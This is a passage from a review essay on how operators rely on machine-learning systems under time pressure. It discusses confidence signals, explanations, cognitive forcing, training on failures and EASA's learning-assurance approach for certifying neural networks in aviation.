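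Engineers therefore add detectors of unfamiliar inputs. One kind raises an alarm when the network's highest probability is low, so it would miss the cow, where that probability was high. Another measures how far the network's internal representation of the new input is from those of the training examples. Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so most of a detector's alarms may be false, as with the conflict alarm described earlier.

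An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause an error. A network may correctly recognise a bus in a colour that wasn't in its training data, and it can fail on an ordinary street scene that no detector would flag as unfamiliar.

### An integrity check for landing

Engineers can sometimes check an output against known facts about the world, without judging whether the input is familiar. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) do this in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* for a network that helps an aircraft find its position from a camera image of the runway.

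The network marks the four corners of the runway in the image. For each coordinate of each corner, it also predicts a standard deviation, which is the typical size of its error. The training loss penalises large errors combined with small standard deviations, as well as standard deviations that are larger than necessary. A second program uses the runway's real dimensions to calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four marked corners.

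The check comes from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. If it has more, it can test whether all the signals agree, and a faulty satellite will usually stand out. In the landing system, four corners provide eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements for a test. The program projects the runway back into the image from the calculated position and compares these corners with the ones the network marked. In simplified form, it adds up the squared differences $r_i$, each divided by the predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

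$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

If the network's errors follow the predicted distributions, $S$ exceeds a threshold $s$ with probability $e^{-s/2}$. A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives false alarms on 1 per cent of images. The system processes at least 30 images a second, so if the errors in successive images were independent, it would raise a false alarm roughly every three seconds, which is far too often. A threshold of 27.6 cuts the rate to one in a million images, or about one alarm in nine hours, but lets larger real errors go undetected.

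The check also depends on how well the network's confidence is calibrated. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20 per cent. Without that correction, $S$ would be about 1.44 times too large, and a threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would give a rate of about 4 per cent.

In their main test, the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's outputs for 1,261 images, to imitate a mistake they describe as common. The check clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones, because no aircraft position is consistent with two correct corners and two badly misplaced ones. The check needs no human judgement, and the system is fast enough for real-time use on an ordinary laptop.

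The check can still miss errors that agree with each other. If the network marked the four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would fit a plausible but wrong position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes weaker as errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated. They also haven't shown that it works in flight, and call for further tests on real-world images. When the alarm sounds, the pilot or an automatic fallback has to take over.

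### What DARPA's programme produced

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme was meant to give military users this kind of warning for learned systems in general. It was planned to include three years of research and one of demonstrations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019). DARPA's page on the programme gives no results.

One contractor, BAE Systems, published *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), which describes a network that judged the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. Planer and Sierchio generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and used half for training. A second system learned which conditions affected the network's performance and used them to predict how accurate the network would be. It also predicted the network's "strategy", meaning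 which group of similar activation patterns would appear inside it.

By the programme's second year, the monitoring system identified more than 95 per cent of the conditions that mattered. It predicted the network's strategy correctly 90 per cent of the time, or 100 per cent when it only had to predict how likely each strategy was. Its predictions of performance scored 99 per cent on a measure called fidelity when it used the full set of learned conditions, and 80 per cent when the researchers restricted it to a short summary covering a few combinations of conditions. The lower figure is more relevant to time-critical work, because a driver or pilot with seconds to spare could only read the short summary. These are a company's results for its own system on simulated images, and the paper reports no trial with human operators.

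DARPA also funded work on robots that reassess their chances during a task, though the resulting paper doesn't say whether the money came from this programme. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated robot deliver cargo across ground with craters and dust. Before setting off, it ran simulations of the journey to estimate its chance of success. On the way, it compared what it observed with what it had predicted, using a surprise index:

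$$SI(e) = \int_{p(x) < p(e)} p(x)\, dx$$

The index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. If the robot predicts that it will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but is actually at 12 metres, the index is about 0.046. A value below 0.05 triggered a new assessment, after which the robot could choose another destination. When the researchers moved the obstacles without updating the robot's map, robots that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than robots that kept their original estimate. When nothing changed, both groups did equally well.

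Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, measured how long a robot's self-assessment takes with a detailed simulator. The surprise check took 0.003 seconds, but a full reassessment averaged 46 seconds, in a task meant to be finished within 60 seconds of driving. A supervisor could learn almost at once that something unexpected had happened, but would have to wait most of a minute to learn whether it threatened the mission. Faster computers or simpler simulations would shorten the wait.

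### Pilots in icing

The best evidence that people can use such signals under time pressure is 20 years old. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid built around a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for partly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

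All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw these updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The groups were small, but the pilots were trained and the task was realistic, with bad consequences for hesitation.

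Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, got a more mixed result with lay people who predicted strangers' incomes from census data. Participants followed the AI more when its confidence was above 80 per cent and less when it was below 60, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that participants had no better alternative, which may also have limited the attempt to teach people a language model's errors. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy likewise suggest that the result depends on whether people know things that can make up for the model's errors. A pilot in icing can feel how the aircraft responds and change course, whereas someone guessing a stranger's income has little to add.

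### When the signal is wrong

People tend to follow a system's confidence reports even when they are inaccurate. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot past craters, either by steering it themselves or by letting it drive. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Accurate reports led to fewer failures than no reports. But some participants got reports chosen at random, and they tended to follow those too. Ratings of trust in the robot barely changed.

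*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested good and bad confidence signals on the same people. Its 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice that was right half the time and labelled as high, medium or low confidence. In 8 puzzles the label fitted the advice, which was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In 7 the label was reversed, and in the other 5 it was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by only 2 when it didn't.

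Fregosi and colleagues conclude that confidence calibration improves decisions. Their experiment shows more directly that people follow confidence labels, which helps when the label correctly indicates whether the answer is right and hurts when it doesn't. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, and a perfectly calibrated system is still wrong on 1 in 10 of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence. The study would classify each of those errors as miscalibrated. The 20-point gain therefore shows what people could achieve with a label that was always right, which no real system provides. The puzzles also came in a fixed order and differed between conditions, so some of the gain may come from the puzzles themselves.

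Still, the finding matters for distribution shift. If people follow wrong advice when it is labeled as confident, a system that becomes overconfident in unfamiliar conditions will mislead them when they most need a warning.

### How to show confidence

Nizri and colleagues tested whether better calibrated predictions change what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. Calibrating the model did not significantly change people's trust or the correlation between its predictions and their actions.

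However, a correlation can't really settle the question, because it measures only how closely people's actions rise and fall with the stated probabilities, and calibration is supposed to correct the level of those probabilities. If an overconfident forecaster lowers its 90 per cent forecasts of rain to 80 and its 80 per cent forecasts to 70, people may benefit by cancelling fewer picnics while the correlation stays the same.

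A further adjustment, which moved the displayed numbers away from the true probabilities, did raise the correlation. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If they treat a stated 90 per cent as 80, the system can display 90 when the true chance is 80. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had similarly found that overstating an AI's confidence could improve people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues warn that this is risky when the stakes are high. It also seems unsuitable for professionals, who would see enough outcomes to learn that a displayed 90 means 80. A later version that displayed the true figure would then mislead them.

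With language models, designers also have to choose which part of an answer the confidence estimate refers to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

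| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading the words significantly increased agreement with the AI, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy. People who saw a figure for each reasoning step ran fewer web searches and followed fewer links, apparently because the display felt like a check. They were also less confident in their own answers.

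The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the results can't isolate the effect of how detailed each display was. The figures for words came from the probability the model assigned to each word, which can be low just because the model could have phrased the same fact differently. The other figures were the model's own estimates, which the researchers note are often overconfident. Better estimates might have helped people more.

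None of these participants had to hurry. A dispatcher with a caller on the line has no time to inspect shaded words or compare five reasoning steps, and even with a percentage she would have to judge whether it is high enough. Her service could run trials beforehand to find the confidence score below which its dispatchers do better than the program. The screen could then show only whether the score is above or below that threshold. The warning must also come early enough. Drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so a confidence score that dropped one second before an impact would warn most of them too late.

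## Do explanations, familiar behaviour, workflow changes and training improve reliance?

Confidence scores are one way to help people decide when to rely on a system. Designers have also tried explaining the system's reasons, changing when people see its advice, making the system behave as its operators would, and training people on its failures. A useful method should lead people to accept wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often. In time-critical work, it also has to fit into the time available.

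Some simple algebra shows why researchers have to look at both kinds of error. Take yes-or-no decisions in which a person and a system disagree, and let $s$ be the share of these in which the system is right. If a measure raises acceptance of correct advice by $\Delta_c$ and acceptance of wrong advice by $\Delta_w$, the share of correct final answers changes by

$$s\,\Delta_c - (1-s)\,\Delta_w$$

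Explanations can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose they make people accept 10 percentage points more of all advice, whether right or wrong. If the system is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it and the person disagree, accuracy in those cases rises by 6 points. If it is right in half of them, accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right in 30 per cent, accuracy falls by 4 points. An experiment with a very accurate system would therefore make the explanations look successful.

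### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in many earlier experiments, the AI did better alone than people did with its help. In one of them, people detected fake reviews 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent of the time with the AI and its explanations. The explanations seemed to help, but the AI alone did better still, at 87.0 per cent.

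They therefore chose tasks and cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions (the part that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed). Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighting on influential words or, for the law school questions, a written argument.

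People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. An explanation of a wrong answer can be convincing because its details may be true. If a beer review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, highlighting the praise may lead a hurried reader to miss the ending.

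In a pilot study, overreliance increased less when the highlighting also showed evidence for the opposite answer. A later version that added this evidence only when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, examined how explanations might help and harm at the same time. Two hundred people judged whether cars cost more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which of the car's features had influenced the AI's answer.

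The researchers' statistical model links how transparent people found the AI to how often they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The direct link was negative ($-0.255$), so people who felt they understood the AI made fewer harmful switches. But these people also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went with more harmful switches. The total is

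$$-0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173$$

On balance, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. Plausibly, people check less when they feel the machine is responsible, and that possibility is a reason to worry about showing explanations to dispatchers.

However, the researchers randomised only the explanations. They measured transparency, competence and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, so people might have rated the AI as competent because they had followed it often. The direct link between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore suggests how explanations could cause overreliance, but doesn't show that they did.

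The few tests of explanations under time pressure, described earlier, gave mixed results. Explanations seemed to make people worse at telling good advice from bad in Haduong and Smith's experiment, while extra information helped the operators in Tatasciore and Loft's.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is any step in a task that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the second, they had to click a button to see the advice, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

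The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. With cognitive forcing, they accepted less wrong advice than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some that they would have done better without. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an employer who introduced one might see the least improvement among the staff who most needed it.

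A 30-second wait could use up all the time a pilot has to follow a collision advisory. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is more practical, but the evidence for it is now less clear. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. About half gave their own answer first, and the others saw the AI's answer immediately.

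In Spillner and colleagues' statistical model, the two-step workflow significantly increased overreliance, with or without explanations, although they summarise the result as no evidence that the workflow reduces it. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, so someone who would otherwise have accepted 40 per cent of the wrong predictions would accept about 51 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's prediction.

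The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Someone who has already looked at a plate of food can see that the AI has missed the rice, but nobody can tell from a table of grades whether a student will drop out. After struggling with such a case, a person may welcome the AI's opinion. All participants in the dropout experiment also saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result depends heavily on those four. The analysis of the meal experiment pooled the three forcing designs, so it is hard to tell how much asking people to answer first contributed.

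Spillner and colleagues mention a study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had to commit to an answer first. Agreeing less is an improvement only if the AI is wrong when they disagree with it.

In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion overrelied on it less but took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle. That delay may be acceptable for a security analyst reviewing an alert, but it is too long for a driver about to hit something.

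### Showing advice only sometimes

Another option is to hide the advice unless someone needs it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether two photographs showed the same man. A face-recognition program gave advice that was right for 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it on about 27 per cent of those pairs, and followed it more readily than advice that appeared automatically. When the program was right, they did slightly worse if they had to ask, because they often didn't ask. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, though the difference wasn't significant. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

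In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs. For comparison, they also judged some pairs with the advice visible from the start:

| Share of all decisions | Advice visible from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Program right, person wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Program wrong, person wrong | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Person right | 92.30% | 93.17% |

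This experiment only partly supports Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but makes people ignore correct advice. People who had already given an answer did resist advice. They kept a wrong answer in 41 per cent of the cases where the program correctly contradicted them, and accepted a wrong contradiction in only 16 per cent. But when the program was right, their final answers were wrong less often than when the advice was visible from the start, as the table shows.

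They also shared the program's mistakes slightly more often. In 1.92 per cent of all decisions, a person's first answer matched the program's wrong answer, so no message appeared and nobody looked again. Counting only the wrong advice that people saw and accepted gives 0.9 per cent, which makes the design look better than it was. The difference in overall accuracy between the two arrangements wasn't statistically significant.

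Still, this design might suit fast work better than most other designs. By the study's figures, a disagreement would interrupt people on about 15 per cent of pairs, so they could finish the other 85 per cent without reading any advice. It would add little work in jobs such as luggage screening, where the person has to inspect the picture anyway. But the participants had unlimited time, so nobody knows whether people would reconsider properly with four seconds left.

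### Assistants that respond to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) argues that an assistant should adapt its behaviour to how much the user trusts it at that moment. In the study, laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, saw the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

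These ratings predicted whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent when it was higher.

The researchers then had the assistant give arguments for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Supporting arguments at low trust reduced underreliance by 13 to 31 per cent, and counter-arguments at high trust reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Final decisions improved in both cases. Always giving supporting arguments didn't work as well, and it made the doctors less accurate.

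Of the measures discussed here, this one comes closest to reducing both kinds of error, but the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. The main comparisons also use only moments of low or high trust. The arguments may change people's later trust, so the moments of low trust in one group may come from rather different people than those in the other.

Speed is a bigger problem, because the assistant relied on people to report their trust after every decision, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour weren't accurate enough. The researchers also made people who got supporting arguments wait 15 seconds before answering, so that they would read the arguments.

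A simpler version reduced overreliance by making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice, but only when their trust was high. As with the checks discussed earlier, a pause is worthwhile if it improves accuracy by more than it raises the chance of acting too late. A dispatcher deciding where to send an ambulance might accept a 10-second wait on a few calls, but a pilot following a collision advisory shouldn't.

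Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to raise low trust by displaying a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking, but it didn't help. The AI wasn't doing any extra thinking, so any trust the message created would have been undeserved.

### Automation that behaves as the operator would

The measures described so far all take up time while the operator is deciding. A system could save time by solving problems the way its operator would, because she would recognise its solution at once. Human factors researchers call this similarity strategic conformance.

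In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested how 16 air traffic controllers responded to advice that matched their own solutions. The controllers first solved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later they saw the same conflicts, disguised, with advice they thought came from automation. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's different but workable one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster.

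The experiment shows that familiarity reduces underreliance on workable advice, since both kinds of advice would have resolved the conflict. It didn't test how people respond when familiar advice is wrong, so familiarity may make people accept advice more often without improving their decisions.

A system that copies its operator could be less useful for catching her mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a controller and a system are each right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 18 per cent of cases and are both wrong in only 1 per cent, so disagreement warns her in nine out of ten cases where she is wrong. If the system copies her perfectly, they are both wrong in 10 per cent of cases and never disagree, so the system can't correct any of her mistakes.

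How much it helps for a system to suggest the solution its user prefers depends on the task. Air traffic controllers can often separate two aircraft safely by turning either one or by changing its altitude. When several solutions are safe, suggesting the one the controller prefers has little downside and saves her the seconds she would need to understand an unfamiliar one. When only one answer is right, as with a diagnosis, a system that makes different mistakes from its user is more useful, provided there is time to settle disagreements.

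Familiarity could also mislead an operator about how a learned system fails. Vafa and colleagues found that people mispredict where a language model will succeed. After a month of seeing a system turn aircraft just as she would, a controller may assume that it will also be as cautious as she is in a thunderstorm, though it may not have learned that caution from its training data.

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, applies a related idea to triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. It concerns decisions that have no agreed right answer, even among experienced medics. The programme set out to identify attributes that affect trusted people's decisions in these cases, and to build algorithms whose choices match those of a particular person or group. In the planned evaluation, triage professionals would read decisions without knowing whether a human or an algorithm had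 made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

The objection about accuracy is weaker here, since nobody can score a value judgement about whom to save as right or wrong. But triage also involves facts, such as whether a casualty is bleeding internally. A medic might delegate to an algorithm that matches her priorities but assesses injuries incorrectly. Studies therefore need to measure patient outcomes as well as willingness to delegate, at least in cases where experts agree on the answer.

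Delegation suits short deadlines because a commander can decide before a mission which choices to hand over. However, the reviewers in such an evaluation judge written decisions without time pressure, so their answers are weak evidence about whether a medic under fire would let the algorithm work or keep intervening.

### Training people on failures

Training also happens in advance, so it needn't slow anyone down later. The simplest kind tells people what the system gets wrong. Ventura and colleagues varied what their 418 participants learned about the skin-lesion program before judging its outputs. One group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the program's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

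This changed people's judgements of individual outputs compared with a group that had seen no examples, though not consistently. It didn't change scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Showing other groups examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both made little difference. The researchers asked people about trust and accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have relied on the program differently.

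People's judgements also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because they never learned whether a prediction had been right. Ventura and colleagues emphasise that the set of cases a person saw mattered far more than the introduction, accounting for about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and the program's performance, compared with 3 per cent for the introduction. Part of this difference arises because the program was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the gap would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same trust rating.

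People may check an automated system more thoroughly after seeing it fail than after only being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnoses, but still not all of it.

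More checking is good in a plant that can run safely for several minutes, but it could make people too slow when they have only seconds to act. Training can cause too much checking by making failures look too common. If an instructor includes 2 failures in 20 practice cases, a trainee may conclude that the system is right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 99.9 per cent. Instructors should tell trainees the real failure rate as well as showing them what a failure looks like.

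The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained some people with an aid that missed faults, some with one that misdiagnosed them and some with one that never failed. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept misdiagnoses. They had apparently learned to check for faults the aid hadn't reported, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Training had also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the later session.

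Some researchers teach people which kinds of case a model gets wrong. Stringham and colleagues found that this helped people anticipate a language model's errors but didn't make the answers they reached with it more accurate. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people relied on a model too much or too little, turned these into short written rules, and had people practise on examples. This raised accuracy by about 5 per cent when people looked for traffic lights in degraded road images, but didn't produce a similar gain on a question-answering task.

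As with confidence scores, the difference may depend on whether people have a better alternative to the model's answer, since a person can often see whether a blurred picture contains a traffic light. The rules also need to be simple enough to remember under pressure. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's study knew the automation's settings but couldn't use that knowledge when they needed it, so people should practise under the deadline.

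### The time each measure takes

Few of these experiments imposed a time limit:

| Measure | Extra time for each decision | Time limit in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | reading time | 30 seconds in one experiment on hotel reviews |
| Wait before the advice | 30 seconds | none |
| Own answer first | about 14 seconds in the timed puzzles | 60 seconds, not enforced |
| Advice only after a disagreement | a second look at about 15% of cases | none |
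| Arguments chosen by trust | 15 seconds for supporting arguments, plus a trust rating | none |
| Pause when trust is high | 10 seconds | none |
| Familiar solutions | none | moving traffic, but no comparison of deadlines |
| Training on failures | none | a running simulation, but no comparison of deadlines |

Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, described earlier, suggest that giving advice after a person's own inspection can work even with very short deadlines, though the researchers tested advice before and after inspection in separate experiments.

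Measures that people complete beforehand, such as training, take no time away from a decision that must be made in seconds, but that doesn't prove they work under a deadline. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training half of a group of operators on a system's failures, giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and varying the deadline between 5, 15 and 60 seconds. If the trained operators rejected more wrong advice than the untrained ones at 60 seconds but not at 5, the training would have taught them to check the advice, which helps only when they have time.

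## What can be shown about a learned system before it is used?

Training, explanations and pauses are meant to improve how operators use a system's output. An organisation can also gather evidence about the system before anyone relies on it. Engineers call this assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, suggests that a software tool used by an aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Time-critical work leaves no time for a full check, so more depends on what engineers can show beforehand.

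### Why conventional assurance doesn't transfer

Aircraft engineers start by asking how bad each possible failure would be. A failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, is allowed to happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours. For a catastrophic failure in a large airliner, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours.

Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) that engineers have applied these numerical limits only to hardware. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in development. Engineers give it a development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how rigorously they must look for such mistakes. They trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test the result. At level A, the tests must also show that each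 condition in the code can by itself change the decision it belongs to.

A neural network would easily pass that last check. Its code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so a few pictures would run nearly all of it, whatever the weights were. But the behaviour that matters comes from the weights, which engineers can't trace to requirements.

A network can also give wrong answers even if nobody made a mistake in developing it. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, so the only chance involved is in which inputs it receives. Pai therefore defines the network's probability of failure as the combined probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This probability can differ between two airports if one has more faded signs.

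Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA called its answer to these problems "learning assurance". Under this approach, engineers would shift much of their effort from the code to the data, the training and the evidence that the network works on data it hasn't seen.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because engineers verify the network twice, once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft.

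Pai's example, adapted from earlier work, is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a part of the airport it mustn't enter. A camera films the ground ahead, and a network looks for No Entry signs.

The first step is to define the network's job and its operating domain. Here the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. The domain would also cover lighting, weather and the state of the signs, and Pai stresses describing how often each condition occurs. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign.

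The safety analysis also sets a numerical target for the network. It rates a missing alert as a minor failure and, after allowing for other causes, permits missed signs to cause 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Flights average two signs each, so the network may miss 2 in every 10,000 signs.

The engineers next set requirements for the data, such as how many pictures they need from each condition and how they will check the labels. They divide the pictures into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set that they keep aside until the end. Random collection may produce too few pictures of rare conditions. If snow at night makes up 1 per cent of taxiing, 10,000 random pictures will include only about 100 of it. Pictures from the same journey also need to stay in the same set, because a network trained on one frame will perform unusually well on the next.

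During training, the engineers record the data, settings and software versions so that others can repeat it. They then verify the trained model on the test set and check whether small disturbances such as blur or raindrops change its answers. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the results of a two-year project on practical methods for this work. The project examined whether the data represent the operating domain, whether good results carry over to new inputs, and how well models withstand disturbances.

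The test must measure something that matters for safety. Accuracy on single pictures isn't enough here, because the system looks at 12 pictures before deciding whether it has seen a sign. Suppose it needs to detect the sign in at least 6 of them, and the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

$$\sum_{j=7}^{12} \binom{12}{j}\, 0.1^j\, 0.9^{12-j} \approx 0.00005$$

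That is half a miss per 10,000 signs, well within the target. But 12 pictures taken within about a second look much alike, so the misses won't be independent. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every picture, the rate is at least 10 per 10,000, five times the target. The engineers therefore have to test the network on the full sequence of pictures taken while approaching each of many different signs, since a test on separate pictures might not reveal the problem, even if it used many of them.

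After this, the engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, often rounding the weights to save memory and time. Rounding might change a score of 0.503 to 0.497, which turns a detection into a miss if the cutoff is 0.5. A slower processor could also process only 6 pictures in the time available. The engineers therefore verify the model again by repeating the tests on the real hardware and comparing the results with the original model's. Finally, they recheck the data and confirm that the finished component meets the original requirements.

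Each step depends on the description of the operating domain. If nobody thought to include signs partly hidden by snow in that description, the data, the training and both rounds of tests can leave them out too, and the process will still appear complete.

### The current aviation rules

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications to support the EU's AI Act in aviation. The proposal sorts systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by analysing information. Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and may act automatically under human oversight. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers both levels and includes learning from labelled and unlabelled data. A second proposal,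 planned for 2026, would adapt the general rules to each part of aviation.

The first proposal isn't law yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

In June 2026, EASA also released a third version of its concept paper on AI. EASA says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper has less force than a proposed rule. The previous version, from 2024, says that it isn't definitive or detailed guidance, though applicants could use it to prepare for approval. It also says that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards rule-based AI, which suggests that assurance already affects what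 engineers choose to build.

Manufacturers also need an accepted way to show that they meet the rules. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to provide one. Its first issue leaves out reinforcement learning and systems that learn during use. The August 2025 draft also stops at assurance level C, the middle of the five levels, and leaves out human factors and information security. SAE International and EUROCAE say that stopping at level C limits the risk from a new technology while the industry gains experience with it.

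A limit based on assurance levels doesn't confine learned systems to jobs where failure is harmless. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that a failure requiring level A software in a large passenger aircraft may require only level C in many small ones, even if the failure would be catastrophic.

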